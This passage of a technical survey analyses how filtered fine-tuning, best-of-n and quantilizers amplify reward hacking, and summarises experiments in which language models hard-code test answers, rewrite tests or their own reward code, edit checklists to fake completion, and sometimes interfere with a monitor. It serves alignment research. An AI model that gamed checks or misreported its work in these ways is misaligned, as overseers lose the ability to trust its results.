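A filter that keeps every attempt scoring at least 0.9 treats honest repairs and hacks alike. After the first round, 4.8% of the remaining attempts (1 in 21) are hacks. Every attempt passes from the second round on, so the share stays at 4.8% however long the loop runs.

The result of return conditioning depends entirely on the return the operator requests. Requesting 1.0 immediately produces only hacks, because no honest repair in the data earned 1.0, while requesting 0.9 produces only honest repairs. The operator would have to know in advance that honest work earns 0.9, and following the instruction to ask for a high return would steer them toward 1.0 instead.

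| Share of hacks after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter at 0.9 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Weighting by reward | 5.3% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Weighting by exp(r/0.1) | 12.0% | 27.0% | 50.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
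| Conditioning on 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The filter is stable only if every honest repair passes. If an unreliable test rejected one honest repair in ten but never a hack, filtering would have the same effect as weighting honest repairs by 0.9 and hacks by 1.0. Hacks would then overtake honest repairs at round 29, as they do with reward weighting.

Now suppose the model can't repair a harder bug honestly, so 99% of its attempts fail and 1% hack the tests. The same filter at 0.9 keeps only hacks, and one exact round takes the policy from 1% hacks to 100%. In a training set with equal numbers of both kinds of bug, hacks make up 9% of the passing attempts if the developer pools them, but 52% of the training signal if every bug gets equal weight. Training on the harder bugs may then also teach the model to hack the tests on bugs it could have repaired honestly.

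Dropping every problem with a pass rate below, say, 5% would exclude this bug and keep the easier one. It would also discard problems where honest solutions are rare but possible, which are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn from.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a formal version of limited selection, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action as q approaches zero.

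Its main property takes one line to prove. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q, and removes the others:

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q.

Every event therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, whether or not anyone thought to measure it. The expected value of any cost that can't be negative rises by at most the same factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains in *New paper* (2015) that picking from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times. No other rule with the same cost limit can guarantee a higher expected score.

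In the three-outcome example, the top 10% of the base policy's outputs consists of the 1% that hack and 9% that repair honestly, so the quantilizer hacks 10% of the time, which equals the bound.

Repetition weakens the bound. If each round keeps the top fraction q of the latest policy's output, k rounds keep the top qᵏ of the original, so an event can become up to 1/qᵏ times as likely. Two rounds of keeping the top 10% leave only hacks. Suppose the base policy also deletes a user's files in one attempt out of 100,000. After one round, it could do so in at most one attempt in 10,000, after three rounds in one in 100, and after five rounds in every attempt.

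Best-of-n has a similar bound. Any event becomes at most n times as likely, because it must occur in at least one of the n samples. Over k rounds the limit rises to nᵏ, so the one-round bound gives little assurance if the developer hasn't fixed the number of rounds.

Optimization pressure also builds up when an agent selects at every step of a long attempt. If it keeps the better half of its possible actions at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Keeping the better half of whole attempts can at most double that sequence's probability. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the method's weaknesses, along with base distributions in which ordinary actions are already very good or very bad.

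*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, objects that performance seems to improve as the operator lowers q, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, narrowing the selection from the top 21% to the top 10% raises the proxy reward only from 0.905 to 0.91 but doubles the share of hacks. The essay also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

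*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea by training networks as quantilizers with the supervised method discussed here, behavior cloning on the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, hopping with a simulated robot, and playing video pinball. In the hopping task, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, and the true reward was how far and how long it hopped. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and earned less true reward than the quantilizers.

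Cloning the top 1% of human demonstrations clearly beat imitating all of them only in the hopping task. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating everything. Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the human demonstrations rather than from how they were selected. The pinball data contained only 380 attempts, so the top 1% was about four.

Carey's theory also restricts the quantilizer's guarantee to proxies that overestimate the true reward by leaving out harms. If the proxy can also miss benefits without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because the quantilizer may discard the demonstrations with those benefits.

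### What limits the pressure over many rounds

A fixed threshold stops selecting once nearly everything passes, but a relative one, such as the top 10% or the best of ten, keeps selecting in every round, even if the only remaining difference between two answers is that one of them involves cheating. The upside-down reinforcement learning loop of Srivastava and colleagues had relative thresholds, because it kept the best attempts so far and raised its commands as those attempts improved.

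Limiting the number of rounds caps how much training can multiply an event's probability. With best-of-10, one round can make an event at most ten times as likely. The right number of rounds depends on how common the hack was at the start and how much the proxy favors it, and the developer usually doesn't know either.

Keeping human data in every round, by contrast, adds honest examples back. Suppose every batch includes demonstrations by people who repaired the bug honestly, and the policy fits the mixture exactly. With the filter at 0.9 and half the data from people, the share of hacks is 2.4% after one round, 1.2% after two and 0.6% after three. Any constant share of honest demonstrations reduces the share of hacks each round, since the filter no longer favors them.

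Best-of-10 needs far more human data than reward weighting to stop hacks from spreading. Selection can multiply the share of hacks by up to ten in each round, so they are certain not to spread only if at least 90% of the batch is human data. With half the data from people, hacks still grow and level off just under 50%. Reward weighting gives hacks only a 1/0.9 advantage once the failures are gone, so 10% human data is enough to stop the growth, though such a small share can do almost nothing under best-of-10.

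### Measured overoptimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In the best-of-n example, it begins at n = 15.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one fixed reward model, the gold model, stand in for human judgment, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimized language models against a proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward along the way. It rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the curves:

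- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger policies started out better than smaller ones, but they overoptimized about as much, and their gold reward peaked at about the same divergence.

In one setup, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty limited how far the policy diverged, much as stopping early would.

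Mroueh gives a theoretical reason for the initial square-root shape. If extreme rewards are rare enough under the base policy, no method can raise the average reward by more than √(2σ²·KL), where σ measures the spread of the base policy's rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is √(KL/2). One round of best-of-10 in the example could have gained at most 0.76, and it gained 0.63. The limit applies to the proxy reward. The true reward can be lower by however much the proxy overrates the selected answers.

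Overoptimization also occurs without a reinforcement learning update. *Direct alignment* methods fit a policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Unlike reward-weighted imitation, these methods also lower the probability of rejected answers, but their training is still a supervised fit to a dataset.

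*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline under best-of-n to the selected answers becoming unlike the typical answers on which the reward model was accurate. It proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers before selection. In the three-outcome example, that would help only if the method used to measure typicality classed the hacks as atypical.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to repair the proxy before anyone optimizes against it. Developers often check an automated judge against expert labels on the model's ordinary outputs. If the judge overrates a kind of output that appears once in a hundred attempts, 20 such checks have an 82% chance of missing it. After two rounds of best-of-10 selection, about 13 of 20 checked outputs would be hacks of this kind.

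Dandapanthula and colleagues use *envelope sampling* to choose which outputs the experts should label. The method starts with all the rewards close to the current judge, and the policy that training on each of them would produce. It weights each output by its highest probability under any of these policies, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In practice, a developer trains a model against the flawed judge, then samples its outputs, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. They prove that envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case factor by which the judge's remaining errors can grow during training.

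The researchers tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A language model revised the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes, and the researchers then trained the Qwen model by direct alignment for 128 updates. A stronger language model took the place of physicians.

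| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary notes from the model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization. The researchers calculated the exact optimum for a KL penalty of 0.25 instead of training a model, and the error rate rose to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. The calculation used the same exponential formula as reward-weighted imitation, so one exact round of that method would have produced the same error rates.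 The envelope labels worked by correcting the proxy, while the optimization pressure stayed the same.

### Why KL distance does not rank methods by risk

Two policies can be equally far from the base policy but carry very different risks. In the three-outcome example, a policy that always repairs the bug honestly has a divergence of 1.61 nats, and so does one that hacks half the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The filter at 0.9 moves the policy further than best-of-10 does (1.56 nats against 1.15) but produces half as many hacks.

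*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an even simpler case. A base policy chooses with equal probability among three worthless answers, and the proxy mistakenly gives one of them a score of 1. One set of policies can move up to 0.28 nats from the base, but only away from the overrated answer. A second set can move only 0.013 nats, but toward that answer, and it reaches the larger gap between proxy and true reward (0.40 compared with 0.33).

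Wahi also calculates exact results for a policy with five possible answers. When the overrated answers are rare, both best-of-n and exponential weighting first raise the true reward from 0.31 to between 0.66 and 0.68, then lower it. When the most common answer is the overrated one, both methods lower the true reward from the start. That answer already has a probability of 50%, so a policy that always gives it diverges from the original by only 0.69 nats. So a tight limit on divergence protects mainly against exploits that were rare to begin with. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that the true reward under best-of-n can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

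Measurements by Gao and colleagues support this. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and it overoptimized more slowly per nat of divergence. Some of that divergence presumably came from changes to the answers that didn't affect the score. But the two methods looked similar when they compared the proxy reward directly with the gold reward. They conclude in their online summary, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that divergence is not a reliable measure of optimization power across methods.

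A small divergence still limits the damage, as it does in Khan and colleagues' bound on forgetting. If the proxy's error lies between −1 and 1, the inequality Wahi uses limits the increase in how much the proxy overrates a policy's answers on average to √(2·KL), whichever method produced the policy. A single round of best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.15 nats, so the limit is 1.5, which is little help when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

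### When the fit is imperfect

Supervised training often applies less pressure than the exact formulas predict. Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model to match the best-of-8 distribution in different ways. Ordinary fine-tuning on the selected summaries minimizes KL(best-of-8 ‖ policy), which mainly penalizes the policy for missing good summaries. Minimizing KL(policy ‖ best-of-8) instead gives a policy gradient update and penalizes the policy for writing summaries that best-of-8 would rarely select. The fine-tuned model reached a clearly lower reward, although both methods had the same target. If selection and fine-tuning are repeated in a loop, this shortfall slows every round but doesn't change which answers the selection favors.

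Errors in the fit can also break a guarantee about rare events. For the policy that deletes files once in 100,000 attempts, an exact quantilizer with q = 10% would delete them in at most 0.01% of attempts. A network that misses the quantilizer's distribution by just 0.001 nats could delete them in 0.14% of attempts, 14 times the bound, with hardly any effect on the training loss. Carey notes more generally that the guarantee applies to the ideal quantilizer, while the trained network learns from only a sample of demonstrations and approximates their distribution.

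Overfitting is a separate risk. In the forgetting experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, training repeatedly on one small filtered batch changed a Llama model far more than the filter required. Suppose 21 of 100 attempts pass the filter and one of those 21 is a hack. Training on them several times may teach the model that exact hack, rather than a 4.8% chance of hacking. A network also applies what it learns from one problem to others, so it may hack on bugs for which its training data contained only honest repairs. A formula for a single problem can't predict how often this will happen.

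## Experiments on reward hacking under supervised training

Researchers measure how far reward hacking generalizes by training language models on tasks with known scoring flaws, then counting how often the models exploit flaws in other tasks.

### Expert iteration on flawed rewards

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran the first such study on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which the highest-scoring answer is not the honest or helpful one. Four sets were for training and contained hacks already familiar from real models, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The other four were for testing and contained more serious hacks. In one of these, the model chooses between a sound program that fails a faulty test and a program that passes every test by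 hard-coding special cases.

The researchers first taught the model to reason in a hidden scratchpad, then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 questions, 100 from each training set. The researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each question, so all the high-scoring examples came from the model itself.

By the end, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the four test sets. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about sorting email to 19 points on the choice between programs. In its reasoning, the model also wrote more often about what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the kinds of reasoning that were rewarded across several flawed tasks, and that this reasoning carried over to new ones.

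Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested plain imitation. GPT-4 wrote high-scoring answers to a mixture of flawed and sound tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo either trained on them or saw 20 of them in its prompt. Hacking on held-out tasks rose to between 1.3 and 2.0 times the rate of the best baseline. This range isn't directly comparable with the 2.6-fold increase, which is relative to the same model before training. The imitation baselines included a model that had learned from honest, helpful answers, and in most settings those answers also raised the hacking rate. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards. Some of the 2.6-fold increase may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selection by reward.

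A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of selection. The researchers took the model's own answers to opinion questions and trained one copy of the model on all of them and another on only the sycophantic ones. The second copy earned higher proxy rewards than the first on every dataset except the email task and the choice between programs. Expert iteration had its largest effect on the choice between programs, so selecting for sycophancy does not explain the whole result.

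Every question in the expert-iteration run had a flawed reward, while in real training only a small share do. The hacks were also easy enough that the model sometimes chose them by accident. The study shows that a supervised loop can spread hacking, but it did not test PPO or any other standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning would spread hacking more.

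### A better search finds rarer hacks

Filtered fine-tuning can reinforce a hack only if it appears in the samples. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection this limit gives. They trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious hacks, from flattering the user to editing a checklist so that unfinished work looks complete. The final task, used only for testing, let the model rewrite the code that computes its reward.

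In the ordinary version, the model made one attempt at each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that scored above a threshold. Two of the three runs stopped after the second task because too few attempts on the third passed. No model trained this way rewrote its reward.

In the other version, the model had up to five attempts within one conversation. After each failure, it saw its score and wrote down how it might do better. The researchers kept the total amount of generated text the same and fine-tuned on the successful attempts as before. In two of three runs, the final model rewrote its reward function, though very rarely.

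Both versions used the same supervised step, so the difference came from the search. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini edited the checklist in 2% of the conversations that allowed reflection and in none of 10,000 independent attempts. Developers who rely on a hack being too rare to sample lose that protection when they improve the search. The evidence comes from only three runs on one small model. The tasks also could not be passed honestly, so every training example was a hack.

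Drawing more samples can also lower the quality of what a filter accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ε, the model answers correctly with probability α, and answers pass at a rate of ρ. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α) ε / ρ.

If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves once in 200 attempts, two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Human experts who regraded accepted mathematics answers found the same trend, with more false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

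### Hacks that survive the filter

A loop that trains on whatever a verifier accepts never uses the true reward. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) concludes that such a loop removes only the errors its verifier can detect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a few of the remaining errors are hacks.

In their environment, the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the problem, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, while the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

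To produce training data, the researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks. The model hadn't been asked to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

The researchers then worked with eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first ran GRPO directly on each model, rewarding it for passing the test and for correct formatting. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the actual game.

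Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned the six honest models on o4-mini's filtered solutions and ran GRPO again. Hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable next token, and 85.0% with random sampling. But Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers could not identify what made those models resistant, but suggested some combination of size, architecture and earlier training.

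### What fine-tuning seeded and reinforcement learning amplified

After fine-tuning and before GRPO, the models almost never hacked, so an audit at that point would have found little. But fine-tuning had taught them a hack that GRPO could reinforce. To confirm this, Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the same GRPO training. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any condition they tried. For this model, neither the contaminated data nor the reinforcement learning would have caused much hacking on its own.

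The training data also determined which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test in nearly every hacked attempt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then varied the share of hacks in fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples. The table shows roughly where the hacking rate leveled off under GRPO.

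| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B did not start hacking after training on the larger dataset, which contained nearly 190 hacks among more than 15,000 examples, but it did after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number, at least for models this small. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked about 60% of the time under direct GRPO but only 19% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 95% honest. The honest examples may have given it a better way to earn the reward before it discovered the hack.

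Training on the number game also made the models hack more on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the researchers showed each model some of the tests and had another language model look for hard-coded answers among the solutions that passed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hard-coded answers in 3% of these solutions at the start and in 38% after both kinds of training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after fine-tuning but rose to 17% after GRPO. The models had learned something broader than the hack in the training data, which was rewriting the test, because on HumanEval they copied expected outputs instead.

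*Countdown-Code* is often relevant even to developers who don't plan to run a supervised loop, because fine-tuning on a stronger model's filtered answers is a common first stage before reinforcement learning. But Khalifa and colleagues did not replace GRPO with repeated filtered fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether a supervised loop would have amplified the same initial reward hacking.

### Why some hacks spread and others fade

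In exact calculations, a pass filter never changes the share of hacks among the accepted answers to a given problem. *Countdown-Code* found a far larger rise in hacking than this predicts for problems a model can solve honestly. Some models even switched from correct solutions to hacks.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trace such departures to the parameters that a network shares across problems. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, a setup small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some conditions the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for all 64. The verifier's error rate was the same in every condition.

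Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem and 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. The 16.0% average is uncertain because one of the ten runs collapsed, and the median run ended at 11%, slightly below the starting rate. A larger learning rate produced a clear increase of 60 percentage points in the share of wrong answers when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. In a control with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made no difference.

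Training raises the probability of a wrong answer on problems where it is accepted and lowers it where it is rejected. Because the problems share parameters, each change affects all of them. A hack that works on only a few problems therefore tends to fade, while one that works on every problem can spread even to those the network could have solved. Rewriting the test in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem, which fits this account, although Li and colleagues did not study that environment.

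Li and colleagues' experiments used policy gradients, not filtered fine-tuning. For a single problem, though, one step of fine-tuning on fresh passing answers points in the same direction as the policy gradient, so a supervised loop with fresh samples should show a similar effect. Nobody has tested this. If it holds, a developer should first fix the verifier errors that the model repeats across problems. In the policy-gradient experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points.

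### Honest answers that still taught hacking

Removing every hack from the training data worked as a remedy in *Countdown-Code*, but a 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows that removing hacks from the final answers is not always enough.

The researchers used programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong, so passing all the tests required a special case for that one. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. For each problem they drew ten answers and selected honest ones, then removed any remaining hacks and inspected the dataset by hand. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers.

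On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. In a control, the researchers trained on the honest answers but kept the instruction, and hacking fell. The difference came from the mismatch between the prompt that produced the answers and the prompt used in training.

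The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts in the dataset, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for a wrong test, then wrote the correct function anyway. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, so it taught the model to think about passing faulty tests even when nobody had asked it to. On new problems, this reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

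This supports the broader claim that training reinforces both a rewarded outcome and the reasoning that leads to it. In supervised learning this is almost literally true, because the model is trained to reproduce the reasoning as part of the text. A grader that checks only the final program therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning bad reasoning from the paragraphs before it.

Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model can pick up traits from a closely related model's output even when the text shows no sign of them. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. In every one, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may be part of the explanation.

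A critic proposed a selection effect instead. Hacking may be so unnatural on some problems that the model talks about it without doing it, and filtering out hacks would leave mostly these problems. Drawing ten answers per problem weakens this objection, because many problems where the model often hacks still have an honest answer among the ten. A better experiment would use only answers whose reasoning never mentions the tests.

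People also disagreed about how surprising the result was. One of the project's mentors counted it as a successful prediction of the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Others replied that many people would have guessed the outcome from a description of the setup, and that earlier experiments had already produced bad behavior from perfectly labeled data. The researchers were not surprised that deleting the instruction pushed the model toward hacking, but they were surprised that this push outweighed a dataset of entirely honest answers. They also said the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They had confirmed it only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of the task.

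*Countdown-Code* includes nearly the reverse experiment, using a method called *inoculation prompting*. During reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues told the model about the loophole and how to use it, and the model hacked in almost every attempt. Without that instruction at test time, hacking almost disappeared. In the earlier experiment, training on honest answers without the prompt that had shaped their reasoning produced a lot of hacking. In both cases, the model's later behavior depended on the prompt that accompanied the training text as well as on whether the text contained a hack.

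*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines what remains after filtering the output of a teacher with an unsafe habit. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' output, compared with at most 3 of 400 examples from the controls. The remaining examples looked harmless, and their visible actions were even milder than the control's, so a student that copied those actions should have become more cautious. Yet a simple word-counting classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly, and its most useful features were format words such as "function" and "method". The biased teachers also wrote much shorter plans. In eight of ten conditions, heavier filtering was associated with more of the unsafe trait in the student. That correlation was not statistically significant, and the teachers with the strongest habits also lost the most examples,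 so it doesn't show that filtering strengthened the trait.

### Why the model family matters

The same demonstrations can affect two models very differently. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13.

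When instructed to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, and Qwen fewer than 5%. A developer who tested only whether the models could hack, and not how readily they did so without being told to, would have rated them as equally risky.

EleutherAI had started with reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Similarly, Qwen3-8B did not hack under direct reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code*. But it was among the models that hacked most once its fine-tuning data included a few examples of hacking, so a model that seems resistant in one pipeline may not be in another.

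Imitating hacks can also affect behavior that has nothing to do with rewards. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on short conversations in which an assistant games its evaluation, many of them unrelated to computers. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026) that the models went on to hack new tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious hacks. Some, but not all, of the models also became misaligned in ways other than reward hacking. Most of the demonstrations were deliberate hacks, a much larger share than the 1.2% that got into *Countdown-Code* by accident.

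Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone to train GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on a varied set of hackable programming tasks. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no broader misalignment on tests of sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users. Kimi did sometimes interfere with a monitor, but it had also done so before training.

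Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, an approach taken from earlier work. Supervised training therefore had worse side effects than reinforcement learning in these models, but the two methods used different data. The insecure code came from an outside dataset, while reinforcement learning reinforced hacks that each model had found itself. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak. Anthropic had earlier found strong misalignment after reinforcement learning on its own production tasks, but its researchers had first trained the model on documents describing the hacks. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would need to fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-OSS on the hacks that the reinforcement-trained copy discovered.

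### Supervised loops beside reinforcement learning

Few studies run both supervised and reinforcement learning on the same task. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) did so in *SuperHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model trained on human preferences. Their supervised loop draws 16 answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and takes a fine-tuning step on it. A penalty on KL(starting model ‖ current model) limits how far the model moves. They compared this method with PPO using its usual KL penalty.

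The supervised loop was much easier to tune. Across 100 runs with varied settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15.0% increased the reward. None of the supervised runs diverged, and 85.4% increased the reward. Once the researchers had found good settings for both methods, though, results varied about equally over 20 random seeds, so the supervised loop's stability advantage was mainly that it needed less tuning. It also took about six times as long to train.

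Stable training did not prevent reward hacking. Without the KL penalty, the supervised loop reached its highest rewards, but the model gave nearly the same answer to many prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one such model replied that the conversation violated community standards. With a strong enough penalty, the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's, though the reward was slightly lower. Both runs used the same supervised loss, so the protection came from the penalty.

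Mukobi and colleagues measured the similarity of answers for the supervised loop but did not report it for PPO. Separately, GPT-4 rated answers for reward gaming on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The supervised model averaged 7.27, PPO 7.03 and the model before either training 7.23, with standard deviations of about 2, so the ratings don't distinguish the methods. The held-out reward model also adds little information, because it usually agreed with the training reward model.

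*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison by testing the two kinds of training under the same verifier errors. Most of the paper concerns filtered fine-tuning. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write complete video games, then fine-tuned it on those that launched without errors. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched had risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game absent from the training data. The researchers repeated the first round with a weaker check that accepted 887 of 888 games, although only 73 of them launched properly. With the same number of training examples, the improvement disappeared.

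One experiment on programming problems varied the mix of correct and incorrect solutions while holding the number of examples constant. Fully correct data raised the success rate by 7.39 percentage points and half-correct data raised it by 3.59, so the benefit was close to proportional to the share of correct solutions. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions had almost no effect as long as enough remained to fill the dataset.

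The pattern changed under GRPO. The researchers compared a verifier that accepts too many wrong solutions with one that rejects too many correct ones, setting the error rates so that the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions was the same for both. The overly strict verifier produced more gradient, much of which pushed the model away from solutions that were in fact correct. Filtered fine-tuning ignores rejected solutions, so a strict filter does almost no harm in a supervised loop but can do harm in reinforcement learning. This is an advantage of supervised training for a developer who would rather reject legitimate solutions than accept a hack.

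However, most of the wrong solutions in these experiments were ordinary failures rather than attempts to game the verifier. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also matched the errors, but not the resulting rewards or how far each method moved the model.

The strongest evidence that reward selection through a supervised loop increases hacking still comes from the two OpenAI models of 2023 and 2024. EleutherAI's fine-tuning and *School of Reward Hacks* show the effect of training on demonstrations that contain hacks, but neither selects data by the trained model's reward. In *Countdown-Code*, reward selection let hacks into the data, and most of the amplification came from reinforcement learning. In the experiment on honest answers, the harm came from the reasoning in the text and the change of prompt, not from flawed labels.

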